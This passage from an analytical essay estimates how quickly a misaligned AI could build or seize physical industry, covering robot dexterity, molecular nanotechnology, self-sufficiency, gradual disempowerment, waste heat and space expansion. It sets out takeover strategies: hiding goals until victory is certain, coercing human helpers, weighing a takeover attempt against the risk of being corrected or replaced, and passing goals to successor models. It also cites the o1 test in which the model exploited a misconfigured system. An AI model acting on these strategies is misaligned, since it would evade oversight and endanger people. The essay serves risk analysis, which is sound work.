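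The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's humanoids will learn human dexterity, because it depends on about 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of each hand and current robots have nothing comparable. Binder agrees that no robot hand comes close to a human one, but thinks most work doesn't require human dexterity. People with simple two-pronged hooks in place of hands can farm and weld, and people with numb fingertips can still lift a brimming glass without spilling it. A machine can also have a tool mounted directly on its arm, so it doesn't need fingers to hold one.

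Cables and other floppy objects are harder for machines to handle. Workers still assemble the bundles of wires in cars almost entirely by hand. Repairs in cramped places, where a mechanic has to work by touch, are also hard to automate. Binder guesses that a few percent of tasks would be too hard for the machines that people could build today. People who had lost other jobs could do those tasks during the first few doublings.

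Some of this is guesswork, because Binder didn't go through construction tasks one by one, and most demonstrations of robot hands involve household chores that require little force. But the trial and error could happen during a build-out that would last several years anyway, and AI systems operating the first clumsy robots could report exactly what went wrong. Binder therefore expects little extra delay, which seems reasonable for work that people already do with ordinary tools.

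### Drexler's molecular machines

Nanotechnology is much further from anything engineers have built. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines the size of large molecules that would build things by moving molecules into place, much as a factory robot places parts. They could make almost any structure chemistry allows, including copies of themselves. Drexler gave the physics in more detail in *Nanosystems* (1992).

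Very small machines can work very fast because their parts travel such short distances. An arm a millionth as long as a human arm, moving at the same speed, completes its stroke in a millionth of the time. Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. In ten hours, one machine would double 36 times and become 68 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough material and energy.

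Nanotechnology is central to the best-known takeover story, which Yudkowsky tells in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In it, an AI gets people to help make the first crude molecular machines. These lead to tiny diamond-like machines that multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it could presumably think of something better.

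For this scenario to work, molecular machines have to be possible, quick to copy themselves, and quick to invent. People often use evidence for one of these as if it supported all three. Bacteria, for example, show that molecular machinery can copy itself quickly, but not that it can be invented quickly, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years or more to produce them.

Cells also don't show that Drexler's version is possible. They are soft and wet, and their parts find each other largely by drifting in water, whereas Drexler's machines would be stiff and dry and would control every movement. No known law of physics forbids such machines, but there may be no practical way to get from present tools to the first one.

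### How fast small machines could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains to estimate how quickly self-copying machines could double. Bacteria can double in hours, but they might be too simple to follow instructions and build a complicated economy. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days at 29°C, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats take about six weeks to double in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the fastest robots might double in days or weeks.

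Epoch AI accepts that animals show physical things can double very quickly, but calls the comparison weak evidence about AI. Someone who prefers a different speed can choose a different animal. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's research note objected that evolution doesn't limit machines, any more than a cheetah limits the speed of vehicles. Another reader suggested that engineers could use biology directly, by growing tissue as fast as insects do and turning it into large living robots.

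Fruit flies also have an easier task than a self-copying industry, because they eat food that other organisms have made, while the industry has to start with ore and sunlight. Duckweed, a floating plant that can double in a couple of days, is a better comparison because it lives on light, air and dissolved minerals, though it makes only more duckweed.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate assumes that robots become easier to make as factories gain experience. They start with a one-year doubling time and fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and calculate that the Earth could power about 100 trillion. By the time there are that many, the doubling time has fallen to a few days on their cautious assumption and a few hours on their middle one. On the most aggressive assumption, it falls below a second. No robot can build another robot in less than a second, so the extrapolation must break down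 somewhere, and it is hard to know whether that happens before or after the doubling time reaches a few hours.

Energy gives a firmer limit. Suppose molecular machines need 100 megajoules to build each kilogram of new machines, and can use a tenth of average sunlight, or about 20 watts per square metre. A layer weighing one kilogram per square metre would take 58 days to collect enough energy to copy itself. Even if new machines began collecting energy as soon as they were built, the layer couldn't double in less than 40 days. A layer a hundredth as heavy could double in about ten hours. Drexler's 1,000 seconds would require a much more concentrated source of energy than sunlight.

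In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas studied machines that would feed on living things. He used the same 100 megajoules per kilogram, nearly all of which would end up as heat. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the world by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume all life on Earth. Faster machines would give off more heat and be easier to detect. Freitas concluded that watchful authorities could notice any of the scenarios in the study early enough to respond.

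That conclusion is too optimistic if the machines double very quickly. The Earth has roughly a trillion tonnes of living matter, not counting water, so converting all of it would take about 10^23 joules. Spread over 20 months, that is about 100 times the world's present rate of energy use. If the machines doubled every hour, their heat output would match the world's present energy use about 20 hours before they finished. Satellites might detect a hot spot somewhat earlier, but only a defence already in place could act in time. The heat limit is therefore poor protection against a fast attack, though it works well against a slow one that depends on secrecy.

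### How fast anyone could invent them

Nobody has built a machine of this kind. The physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the research in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) and found that it consisted largely of computer simulations by a small group. Experimenters could move single atoms on a surface, but they had not built diamond structures in the way the simulations proposed, let alone a machine that copies itself. titotal doubted that an AI could skip the long programme of experiments that seems not to have been done.

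AI forecasters and the founder of a company trying to build Drexler's machines have also discussed at length online how much of that programme pure thought could replace. The founder thinks molecular nanotechnology is achievable but will take years of laboratory work that an AI could neither skip nor easily hide.

The founder's main reason is that chemists can't simulate the relevant reactions accurately enough. Exact calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of atoms grows, so chemists use approximations. The most popular one, in its basic form, leaves out the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, which matters a great deal in machines this small. Corrected versions are still approximations. According to the founder, simulations of diamond-building reactions that needed less computing power gave very precise predictions that proved wrong in the laboratory. An AI that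 had only the simulations couldn't tell which ones to trust, and published experiments are too few and too unreliable to show which are right.

One forecaster replied that a superintelligence might find patterns in existing data that people have missed, or invent better approximations. It could also restrict itself to designs whose behaviour is easier to predict, or email a laboratory and ask for the few measurements it needed most. Another forecaster imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with limited computing power and almost no experiments, and gave them about a 40% chance of inventing nanotechnology.

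The founder thought the scientists would certainly fail, because thinking would help them no more than it would help someone guess how many fingers another person is holding up behind their back. The comparison is unfair because the behaviour of molecules, unlike the number of fingers, follows from equations that physicists have known for a century. Better mathematics could make those equations easier to solve, and AI has recently become very good at mathematics. The founder's argument is stronger for the first working machine, since even good approximations need to be checked against real surfaces, which have flaws.

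A superintelligence would have no reason to avoid experiments, except to keep its plans secret. The research time would depend on how many rounds of experiments it needed and how long each one took. A hundred rounds at a week each would take nearly two years, while automated microscopes that finished a round every day would need just over three months. Nobody knows whether a hundred is close to the right number, so Cotra's estimate of a year or two can't be ruled out, but it isn't a safe basis for planning. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring atom-by-atom manufacturing forward by years or decades, but they also warn that experiments and supply chains for specialised materials might keep technology from accelerating much.

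If the experiments take a decade, AI could not kill everyone with nanotechnology soon after becoming superintelligent, as some stories describe, but it may still be as dangerous by other means. The forecaster who proposed the thought experiment thinks the dispute is mostly unimportant, because weaker AI will probably make people obsolete before any AI is clever enough to invent such machines, and AI that already does most of the world's work may not need nanotechnology to take control.

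## Taking power before owning an independent industry

A misaligned AI wouldn't need its own factories if it could take control of the ones people have already built. It could take more than a decade to grow from a small start to the size of the American economy, whereas someone who takes over a government gains control of the country's economy immediately. Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union through a party office and a series of well-timed alliances, while other people ran the railways and steelworks.

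An AI might gain power in a similar way, by influencing people and institutions until they did what it wanted. It might instead seize power by force, accept that much of industry would collapse, and rebuild slowly afterwards. Or it might wait while people put AI in charge of more of industry because that was profitable. None of these paths requires fast physical expansion, but they all depend on how long the AI would keep needing people.

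### Surviving without people

AI is *self-sufficient* if it could keep its chips, power and machines running without human labour. Cotra's stricter definition, on Planned Obsolescence, requires that the AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Robots would have to run and repair the power stations that supply the AI. They would also have to repair the data centres and each other, using spare parts that some factory still made. Chips wear out, so the AI would need chip factories and the mines that supply them with very pure quartz. Trucks and ships would have to carry the parts, chips and quartz. Over longer periods, the AI would have to replace materials that ran short and protect its machines from rare events such as solar storms.

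AI could have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient if people still ran the power stations. Today it has neither the skills nor the machines. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that if people stopped working in any major sector, that sector's output would fall to zero. Tractors, for example, would sit unused in the fields.

Cotra says AI has reached *adequacy* in a sector when it could barely keep the sector going without people, *parity* when losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Self-sufficiency is roughly adequacy in everything that goes into making and running AI. Cotra expects that by the time AI reached supremacy in all of this work, every country would rely on a fully automated military and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

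Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible by 2031 and more likely than not by 2036. In the Asterisk conversation, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because they depend on what thousands of workers know, such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that smarter AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee's example gives good reason to doubt that an AI could take over a chip factory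 it had never worked in, but much less reason to doubt an AI that had been running the factory for years.

### Winning with people's help

An AI could rule people while still depending on them, as every human ruler has. Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no smarter than people could do this through sheer numbers.

Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The same number of operations used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. With Binder's central figure of 10^15 operations per second, it could run about 30 million.

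The copies could earn money and rent more computers. Meanwhile, companies and armies would probably give other AI systems control of vehicles, robots and weapons. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave well for most of this time, as people do before a revolution, and to act together once they are likely to win. A few might get caught misbehaving earlier, but he doubts this would make the world stop using AI.

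Karnofsky acknowledges that people could switch off the servers, but argues that AI systems could recruit human allies by persuading, paying or threatening them, and run on computers that those allies officially owned. The authorities might then not know which computers to switch off. He adds that AI systems in different companies and governments wouldn't keep each other in check if they all coordinated against people.

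That last reply assumes that AI systems would coordinate with one another, which may not hold. Systems trained separately by rival companies might have different goals, and each might do better by exposing the others than by joining them. Karnofsky openly takes coordination as a premise. He argues about what a united population of AI systems could do, and leaves the case for expecting one to later posts.

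Even a united population of AIs would be in trouble if it depended on a large number of people and many of them refused to work. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of workers to sustain today's AI systems. The AIs could threaten or deceive some of them, and if they needed only a few thousand, a small group of coerced workers and willing helpers might be enough. Cotra therefore wants researchers to estimate how many workers AI systems need and track the number. If it started at 30 million and halved every year, it would take about 15 years to fall to 1,000.

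Lee thinks the number of people AI needs would stay in the millions for a long time, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine. But he agrees that AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this.

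### Seizing power and rebuilding later

AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could look after itself would probably destroy itself too. It could practise the necessary skills first, but people would notice an AI running its own power grid or chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about surviving, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

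Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer concludes that it would be immensely hard but not impossible. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The AI would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that posed the threat, get people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating without human support after society began to collapse.

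*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that controlled the world could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

This order of events seems right, but Germany invaded the Netherlands with an army equipped by its own factories, and the Dutch regained their freedom five years later because other countries were still fighting. An AI would need a force that people found as credible as Germany's, and it would keep control only if nobody left could challenge it.

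In 2025, an AI safety researcher and a commenter debated online how an AI would manage if civilisation collapsed. The researcher expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly and to need very little computing power. The commenter thinks many takeover stories rely on an unstated assumption that superintelligence makes logistics trivial, for instance through nanotechnology.

Without such technology, the commenter argued, a violent takeover would destroy the trade and supply chains that keep AI running. Power grids would fail within days, and robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months. Even an AI that prepared well would need months or years to replace human supply chains. The commenter thought an AI that hadn't automated the economy beforehand might need at least 300 to 3,000 years to restart robot production, because people have already used up the most accessible resources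 and the AI would have little computing power left.

The researcher replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies, leaving one AI as capable as John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with its own solar panel and controls two robots. Whenever the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts. The AI has no enemies and no deadline, so it can take as long as it likes to learn to make chips.

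The commenter had been picturing an AI that relied on the grid. The commenter agreed that an AI with an independent solar panel could rebuild, though "painfully and slowly", but still thought the delay mattered, because an AI that can't strike at once has to gather chips and robots first, which gives people time to contain it or make a deal with it.

Much of the remaining dispute is over how many chips a dangerous AI would need. Binder's central estimate is that one modern AI chip could do the thinking of about four people. In a sunny place, a one-kilowatt chip could run day and night on about 30 square metres of ordinary solar panels with batteries. But at the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power, one human-level mind would need about 25 chips. The commenter expects the first dangerous AI to need far more computing power than the researcher expects. An AI that needed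 a whole data centre would depend on a much larger power supply, which somebody would have to maintain.

### How long salvaged equipment would last

Solar panels would probably last for decades. Özkalay, Quest and colleagues followed six Swiss solar power systems for about thirty years and found that they lost an average of 0.24% of their performance a year, a rate that would leave them with 93% of their original output after three decades. But Tsanakas, Babics and colleagues (2026) found a group of panels in a Mediterranean climate that lost 2.56% a year, and laboratory tests on panels from the site showed losses of 33% to 70% over 15 years. An AI could choose the best panels from a very large number, so a few bad batches wouldn't matter. Its batteries would probably wear out sooner than the panels, which might leave it working only in daylight.

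Estimates for AI chips vary more. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites critics who give them a realistic life of two or three years, while AI Impacts gives five to seven. But companies often retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power can earn several times as much from newer chips, so old ones may not be worth running. An AI alone on Earth would have no newer chips to switch to, so it could run its old ones until they physically failed.

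Chips can keep working much longer than three years. Goedecke notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old AI chips at full use, and that Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020. The table compares a failure rate from a Meta study, cited by Gulf News, with one from a user of an academic cluster who reported losing less than 20% of its chips in six years.

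| Chips failing each year | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (academic cluster) | 69% | 48% | 16% |
| 9% (Meta) | 39% | 15% | 0.9% |

These figures assume that old chips fail no more often than new ones, which is optimistic. But an AI could run its chips cooler than companies do and keep spares in storage. If it salvaged 100 million chips and lost 9% a year, it would still have about 900,000 after 50 years, so it would have decades to learn to make new ones.

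Copying today's chip industry would be very hard. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, according to dnhkng's *The Silicon Leash*. A factory that uses these machines costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. The researcher in the online debate thinks an AI could use a much simpler method that draws circuits with a beam of electrons. This method is far too slow for a profitable company, but an AI could fill warehouses with the machines. If 9% of its chips failed each year, it would have to make only about 250 a day to keep a million running. It would still need very pure materials and equipment for hundreds of other steps, so building its own chip industry seems more likely to take decades than years.

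Robots would be a more urgent problem. Lee worries about robots whose elbow motors wear out after a week. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns. If repairing it takes 10 hours of another robot's work, including the search for parts, repairs use a tenth of the robots' working time, leaving the rest for building more robots. If a repair takes more than 100 hours, the robots break down faster than they can fix each other, and eventually none work.

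A population of two robots could easily die out by bad luck. If each robot is out of order 10% of the time and they fail independently, both will be out of order at once about 1% of the time, or three to four days a year, and then nothing can repair them. With ten robots, the chance that all are broken at any given moment is one in ten billion. An AI would therefore be much safer starting with a few hundred robots than with two.

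The researcher seems right that rebuilding needs no new physics, and the commenter seems right that it would be slow. But a slow recovery is possible only if nobody interferes. A few survivors with hammers could destroy two robots and a solar panel, so the AI would first need a nearly complete victory. Without its own industry, it would have to win using human weapons and helpers, or wait until people had given it more resources.

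### Handing over industry by choice

People have strong reasons to hand industry over to AI, and they would be expanding it on the AI's behalf. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said he expects enormous pressure to build a robot economy run by superintelligence, because whoever builds one first will gain huge economic and military advantages.

No AI even has to seek power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could permanently lose control through steady progress, without a sudden jump in ability or a conspiracy among AI systems. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of American output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies mostly employ people to make what other people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason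 to educate their citizens and listen to them. If AI does the work and fights the wars, companies and governments lose these reasons to serve people.

People would still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices would have less effect. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose to faster competitors. As AI companies grew richer, they could lobby against laws that protected human jobs, and AI could help them win over the public. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while losing their influence. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

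This could happen without explosive growth. Suppose AI systems direct 1% of the economy, and that part grows 15% a year while the rest, which people direct, grows 3%. The two parts would be equal in size after about 42 years. By then, the part people direct would be 3.4 times its original size, so people might feel better off than ever.

The change may also look harmless at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone, so early losses would look like ordinary competition between workers. Steady progress in AI can still lead to sudden job losses. In *Organizing Intelligence*'s (2026) economic model, firms can gradually reduce their share of human workers, and then a whole industry can switch to AI once that becomes cheaper. A government that planned its response around the gradual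 stage could be unprepared for the sudden switch.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects, as Grace does, that the income from AI's work would go to its human owners, and adds that governments could tax any wages AI systems earned. Most people might lose their influence, but it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose theirs if their AI systems gave them honest advice. These leaders would have strong reasons to stop the process, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The essay guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few people.

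That is convincing if the AI systems are aligned. If they are not, owners who have let AI run their factories, legal systems and armies might no longer be able to enforce their property rights.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but hardly any that slows them down. People organise, strike and vote when they feel threatened, and the mere expectation of superintelligence might cause a political upheaval before it arrives. A long, unopposed slide into powerlessness seems unlikely. But opposition needs to come while the opponents still have something to bargain with, because a general strike would be almost no threat if people did only 1% of the work.

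*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People can therefore depend on AI without being permanently disempowered. A city that lets AI run its water supply, for example, can still go back to human control if it has engineers who could take over. If the last of those engineers retires and nobody trains new ones, the city loses that option, though nobody decided to give it up.

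### What an AI would risk by waiting

An AI whose goals extend millions of years into the future might be very patient, because a ten-year delay would matter very little to it compared with the risk of losing everything in a failed attempt to take power. But while it waits, people might discover its real goals, retrain it, or replace it with a newer model.

Suppose an attempt now would succeed with probability *p*, and an attempt next year with a higher probability *q*. If *h* is the chance that people catch, correct or replace the AI in the meantime, waiting is better for it when:

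(1 − *h*) × *q* > *p*

For example, suppose waiting would raise its chance of success from 10% to 20%. If *h* is 30%, waiting gives it a 14% chance overall, so it should wait. If *h* is 60%, that chance falls to 8%, so it should act now or not at all.

The table shows how likely an AI is to last until self-sufficiency at different values of *h*. The first two periods are Cotra's estimates for when self-sufficient AI becomes possible and when it becomes more likely than not. The third is Lee's median.

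| Annual chance of being caught, corrected or replaced | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | almost never |

Slow expansion protects people well if the annual risk to the AI is high. At 10% a year, an AI that has to wait 50 years is about 70 times less likely to survive the wait than one that has to wait ten. The risk should be well above 10% now, because developers replace their leading models so often. An AI that expected to be replaced within months might make a desperate early attempt to take power, which could do serious damage but would probably fail and give people a warning. It might also accept a deal, since even a modest guaranteed reward can be worth more than a small chance of taking over.

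Replacing a misaligned model protects people only if the new model has different goals. If misaligned AI systems do most of the work of training their successors, they might pass on their goals, and a series of twenty models could then wait as long to act on those goals as a single model that was never replaced. The same problem arises without deliberate effort by the models if each one learns from the previous one's output and developers never find the original fault.

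Extra years also do little good if nobody can detect the problem. OpenAI's agents left each other notes for months before anyone noticed, and they weren't trying very hard to hide. If an AI behaved perfectly until it was sure of winning, people couldn't discover its goals by watching what it did. They would have to examine how it works inside, so the value of a slow expansion depends heavily on whether that kind of research succeeds in time.

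An AI has especially good reason to wait if people are automating industry anyway. AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI that practises running chip factories and power grids, but people would see nothing suspicious if they had given it that job. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are still essential. The AI might not know either, which would give it a reason to keep waiting until it did.

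## When growth alone would crowd people out, and expansion into space

An AI could also kill people without attacking them, by building so much that they could no longer live on Earth. Soares made this argument in an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), saying that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world and that most transformations would kill people, because they can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. On another podcast, Clearer Thinking, he described human deaths as a side effect of AI using the world's resources for its own ends.

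*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an extreme version, in which a superintelligence boils the oceans to cool its machines. Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their best guess at what physics allows in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website. They consider the individual technologies speculative but are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits.

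Neither argument includes a timescale. How long people would have depends on how much industry it takes to make the Earth unlivable and how fast that industry grows.

### Running out of land

Binder estimates that lightweight solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, so reaching 6,000 would take 8.4 doublings. If energy use doubled every 1.2 years, that would take about 10 years, plus a few more because the first doubling is slower. It would take about 190 years at today's pace of economic growth, which is one doubling every 23 years.

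The industry would cover most of the land near the end of its expansion. Deserts outside the polar regions make up roughly a fifth of the world's land, enough for about 1,200 terawatts. If the industry doubled every 1.2 years and built only in deserts, it could grow for about seven years without taking any farmland. It would then cover all the remaining land, including every farm, in less than three years.

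### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Waste heat therefore hardly matters to the climate today. But another 1,000 terawatts of it would add about 2 watts per square metre, nearly three-quarters of the present greenhouse figure.

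A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its surface averages about 288 kelvin (15°C). If *H* is the added heat in watts per square metre, the new temperature is roughly:

288 × (1 + *H*/240)^(1/4)

For 1,000 terawatts, the formula gives warming of 0.6°C. The true warming would probably be two or three times as high, because warmer air holds more water vapour and melting ice exposes darker ground. Balbi and Lingam consider warming of 6°C and of 42°C, which by this formula would take about 10,500 and 89,000 terawatts. They find that a planet like the Earth could become uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years even if energy use grew only 1% a year.

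Boiling the oceans is much harder. Heating all the seawater to boiling point within a year would take about 16 million terawatts, nearly 100 times the sunlight that reaches the planet. The heat flowing out of the Earth's interior is far too small, since Freitas puts it at 0.05 watts per square metre, or about 25 terawatts in total. An AI would need an enormous amount of fusion power, or energy collected in space.

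The table shows how long energy use would take to reach each level, starting from 18 terawatts.

| Level | Terawatts | Doubling every 16 days | Every 1.2 years | Every 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels fill the deserts | 1,200 | 3 months | 7 years | 140 years |
| Added heat equals present greenhouse forcing | 1,400 | 3 months | 8 years | 140 years |
| Solar panels fill all land | 6,000 | 4 months | 10 years | 190 years |
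| Added heat for 6°C of warming | 10,500 | 5 months | 11 years | 210 years |
| Added heat for 42°C of warming | 89,000 | 6 months | 15 years | 280 years |
| Enough to bring the oceans to a boil in a year | 16 million | 10 months | 24 years | 460 years |

The warming itself would come later, because oceans heat up slowly.

Solar power adds less heat than fission or fusion, because the sunlight would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. A solar panel adds heat only if it is darker than whatever it covers. Suppose that sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, and that a panel reflects 10% of it and delivers 40 watts of electricity. On bright sand that reflects 35%, the panel absorbs an extra 50 watts, so it adds 1.25 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. On dark ground that reflects 15%, it adds only 0.25 watts. A fission or fusion plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity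 adds 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that was already arriving. That is nearly true on dark ground. But if deserts are as bright as in the example, filling them all with panels would add about 1,500 terawatts of heat, slightly more than today's greenhouse gases add. Engineers could offset this by making other surfaces more reflective, but that would take a lot of land.

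Zhu and Zhu also expect heat to become the main limit on AI's growth within decades. The table supports this prediction only if energy use grows far faster than it does now. If growth stays near today's rate, waste heat will remain a minor problem for the rest of the century.

### Whether anyone can stop the growth

Slow growth delays these harms but does not prevent them. An economy that doubles every 23 years still runs out of land eventually if nobody restrains it. People can avoid these harms even when the economy doubles every 1.2 years, if they can stop its growth at 500 terawatts.

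They would have some advantages. Land use and total energy use are easy to measure. Waste heat also stops when the machines stop, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a government that acted late could still undo much of the damage, as long as it could switch the machines off.

But fast growth leaves governments little time to react. If they set a limit at half the dangerous level and industry ignores it, governments have one doubling time to respond. That is 23 years at today's pace, 1.2 years in a faster case, and about two weeks in the fastest case. Like a ban on robots, a limit would have to cover at least the countries with large heavy industries.

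Many living things stop growing and survive, which undercuts Zhu and Zhu's argument that halting growth would be a mistake in any case because systems that stop growing die. A mature forest can stay about the same size for centuries, and adult animals live for years without getting bigger. People who were still in charge could decide that 500 terawatts was enough.

Misaligned AI systems might have no reason to make that choice. An AI that valued computation for its own sake would have less of it if it left farmland alone, and would gain nothing it cared about in return.

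### A little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argued against the view that superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because there is much more energy and material elsewhere. This view is popular among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that share of its energy if it left a gap to keep the Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford it doesn't give Arnault a reason to hand it over, and he would need to want something that the $77 could buy.

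People might hope to trade for the sunlight. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each specialises partly in what it does relatively well and they trade, Freedonia saves an hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

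The law guarantees a gain from trade, but the gain may be too small to live on. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than the hay they ate. Feeding one person takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland. Covered with Binder's solar panels, the same land would supply about 80 kilowatts, enough to run 80 AI chips. By Binder's central estimate, those chips could do the thinking of about 300 people working day and night, and a person who had to pay for the land by working would have to compete with them.

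Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one superintelligence to want nearly all the sunlight. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model as evidence that AI systems can be very persistent. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, but the program had failed to start. It found a misconfigured control system, used it to launch a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the text.

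This shows that a model can be resourceful in finishing a small task with a clear end, but not that an AI would want ever more energy. Yudkowsky's better argument is that companies keep building more ambitious systems because these earn more money. If 99 superintelligences were content with a few gigawatts each and one kept expanding, the 99 would make little difference to what happened to the Earth unless they stopped the expanding one.

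One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong objected, citing Christiano's argument that a superintelligence might care about people slightly, which could be enough because saving them would take so little of its resources. Another estimated that Arnault has given about 0.1% of his wealth to charity, a share more than a million times as large as the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Others replied that an AI that cares a little might not care enough to give up those resources, or might care about a distorted version of people, such as simulations that keep smiling.

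Another objection was that taking resources by force is difficult because people fight back. One reader thought AI systems might therefore prefer to trade. That is plausible while people still have armies and AI systems depend on human workers, but this preference would not protect anyone once AI systems could take resources by force with little difficulty.

Yudkowsky seems right to reject the argument the essay was written to refute. The size of the solar system can't protect people from an AI that is completely indifferent to them. If the AI does care about people, they hardly need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, and the Earth receives about 200,000 times as much from the Sun.

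Sparing the Earth would require a bigger sacrifice early in an AI's expansion, though. The AI would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap in a finished ring of collectors, but at the beginning all of its industry would be on the Earth, and leaving the planet alone would mean giving up most of the land, metal and sunlight within reach. Mining companies today mine in Australia rather than on the asteroids, which contain far more metal, because Australia is easier to get to. An AI that cared about people only slightly might therefore be most dangerous in its early years. How long those years lasted would depend on how quickly it could move its industry into space.

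### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how quickly industry could grow in space. They wanted to know whether a civilisation could spread beyond its own galaxy, and concluded that it could fairly easily if it had a Dyson swarm, an enormous number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The six hours of the title are roughly how long the Sun takes to emit the energy needed to launch probes to other galaxies.

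Their source of material is the planet Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Robots mine the planet, make solar collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors send power back, and the robots use it to mine and launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg make four main assumptions:

- Half of Mercury's mass is usable.
- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power.
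- A tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet, and mining, processing and losses account for the rest.
- Turning rock into working collectors takes five years.

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material leaves in the last four. The calculation appears in an early version of the paper, and the published version cuts the discussion of launching to one paragraph.

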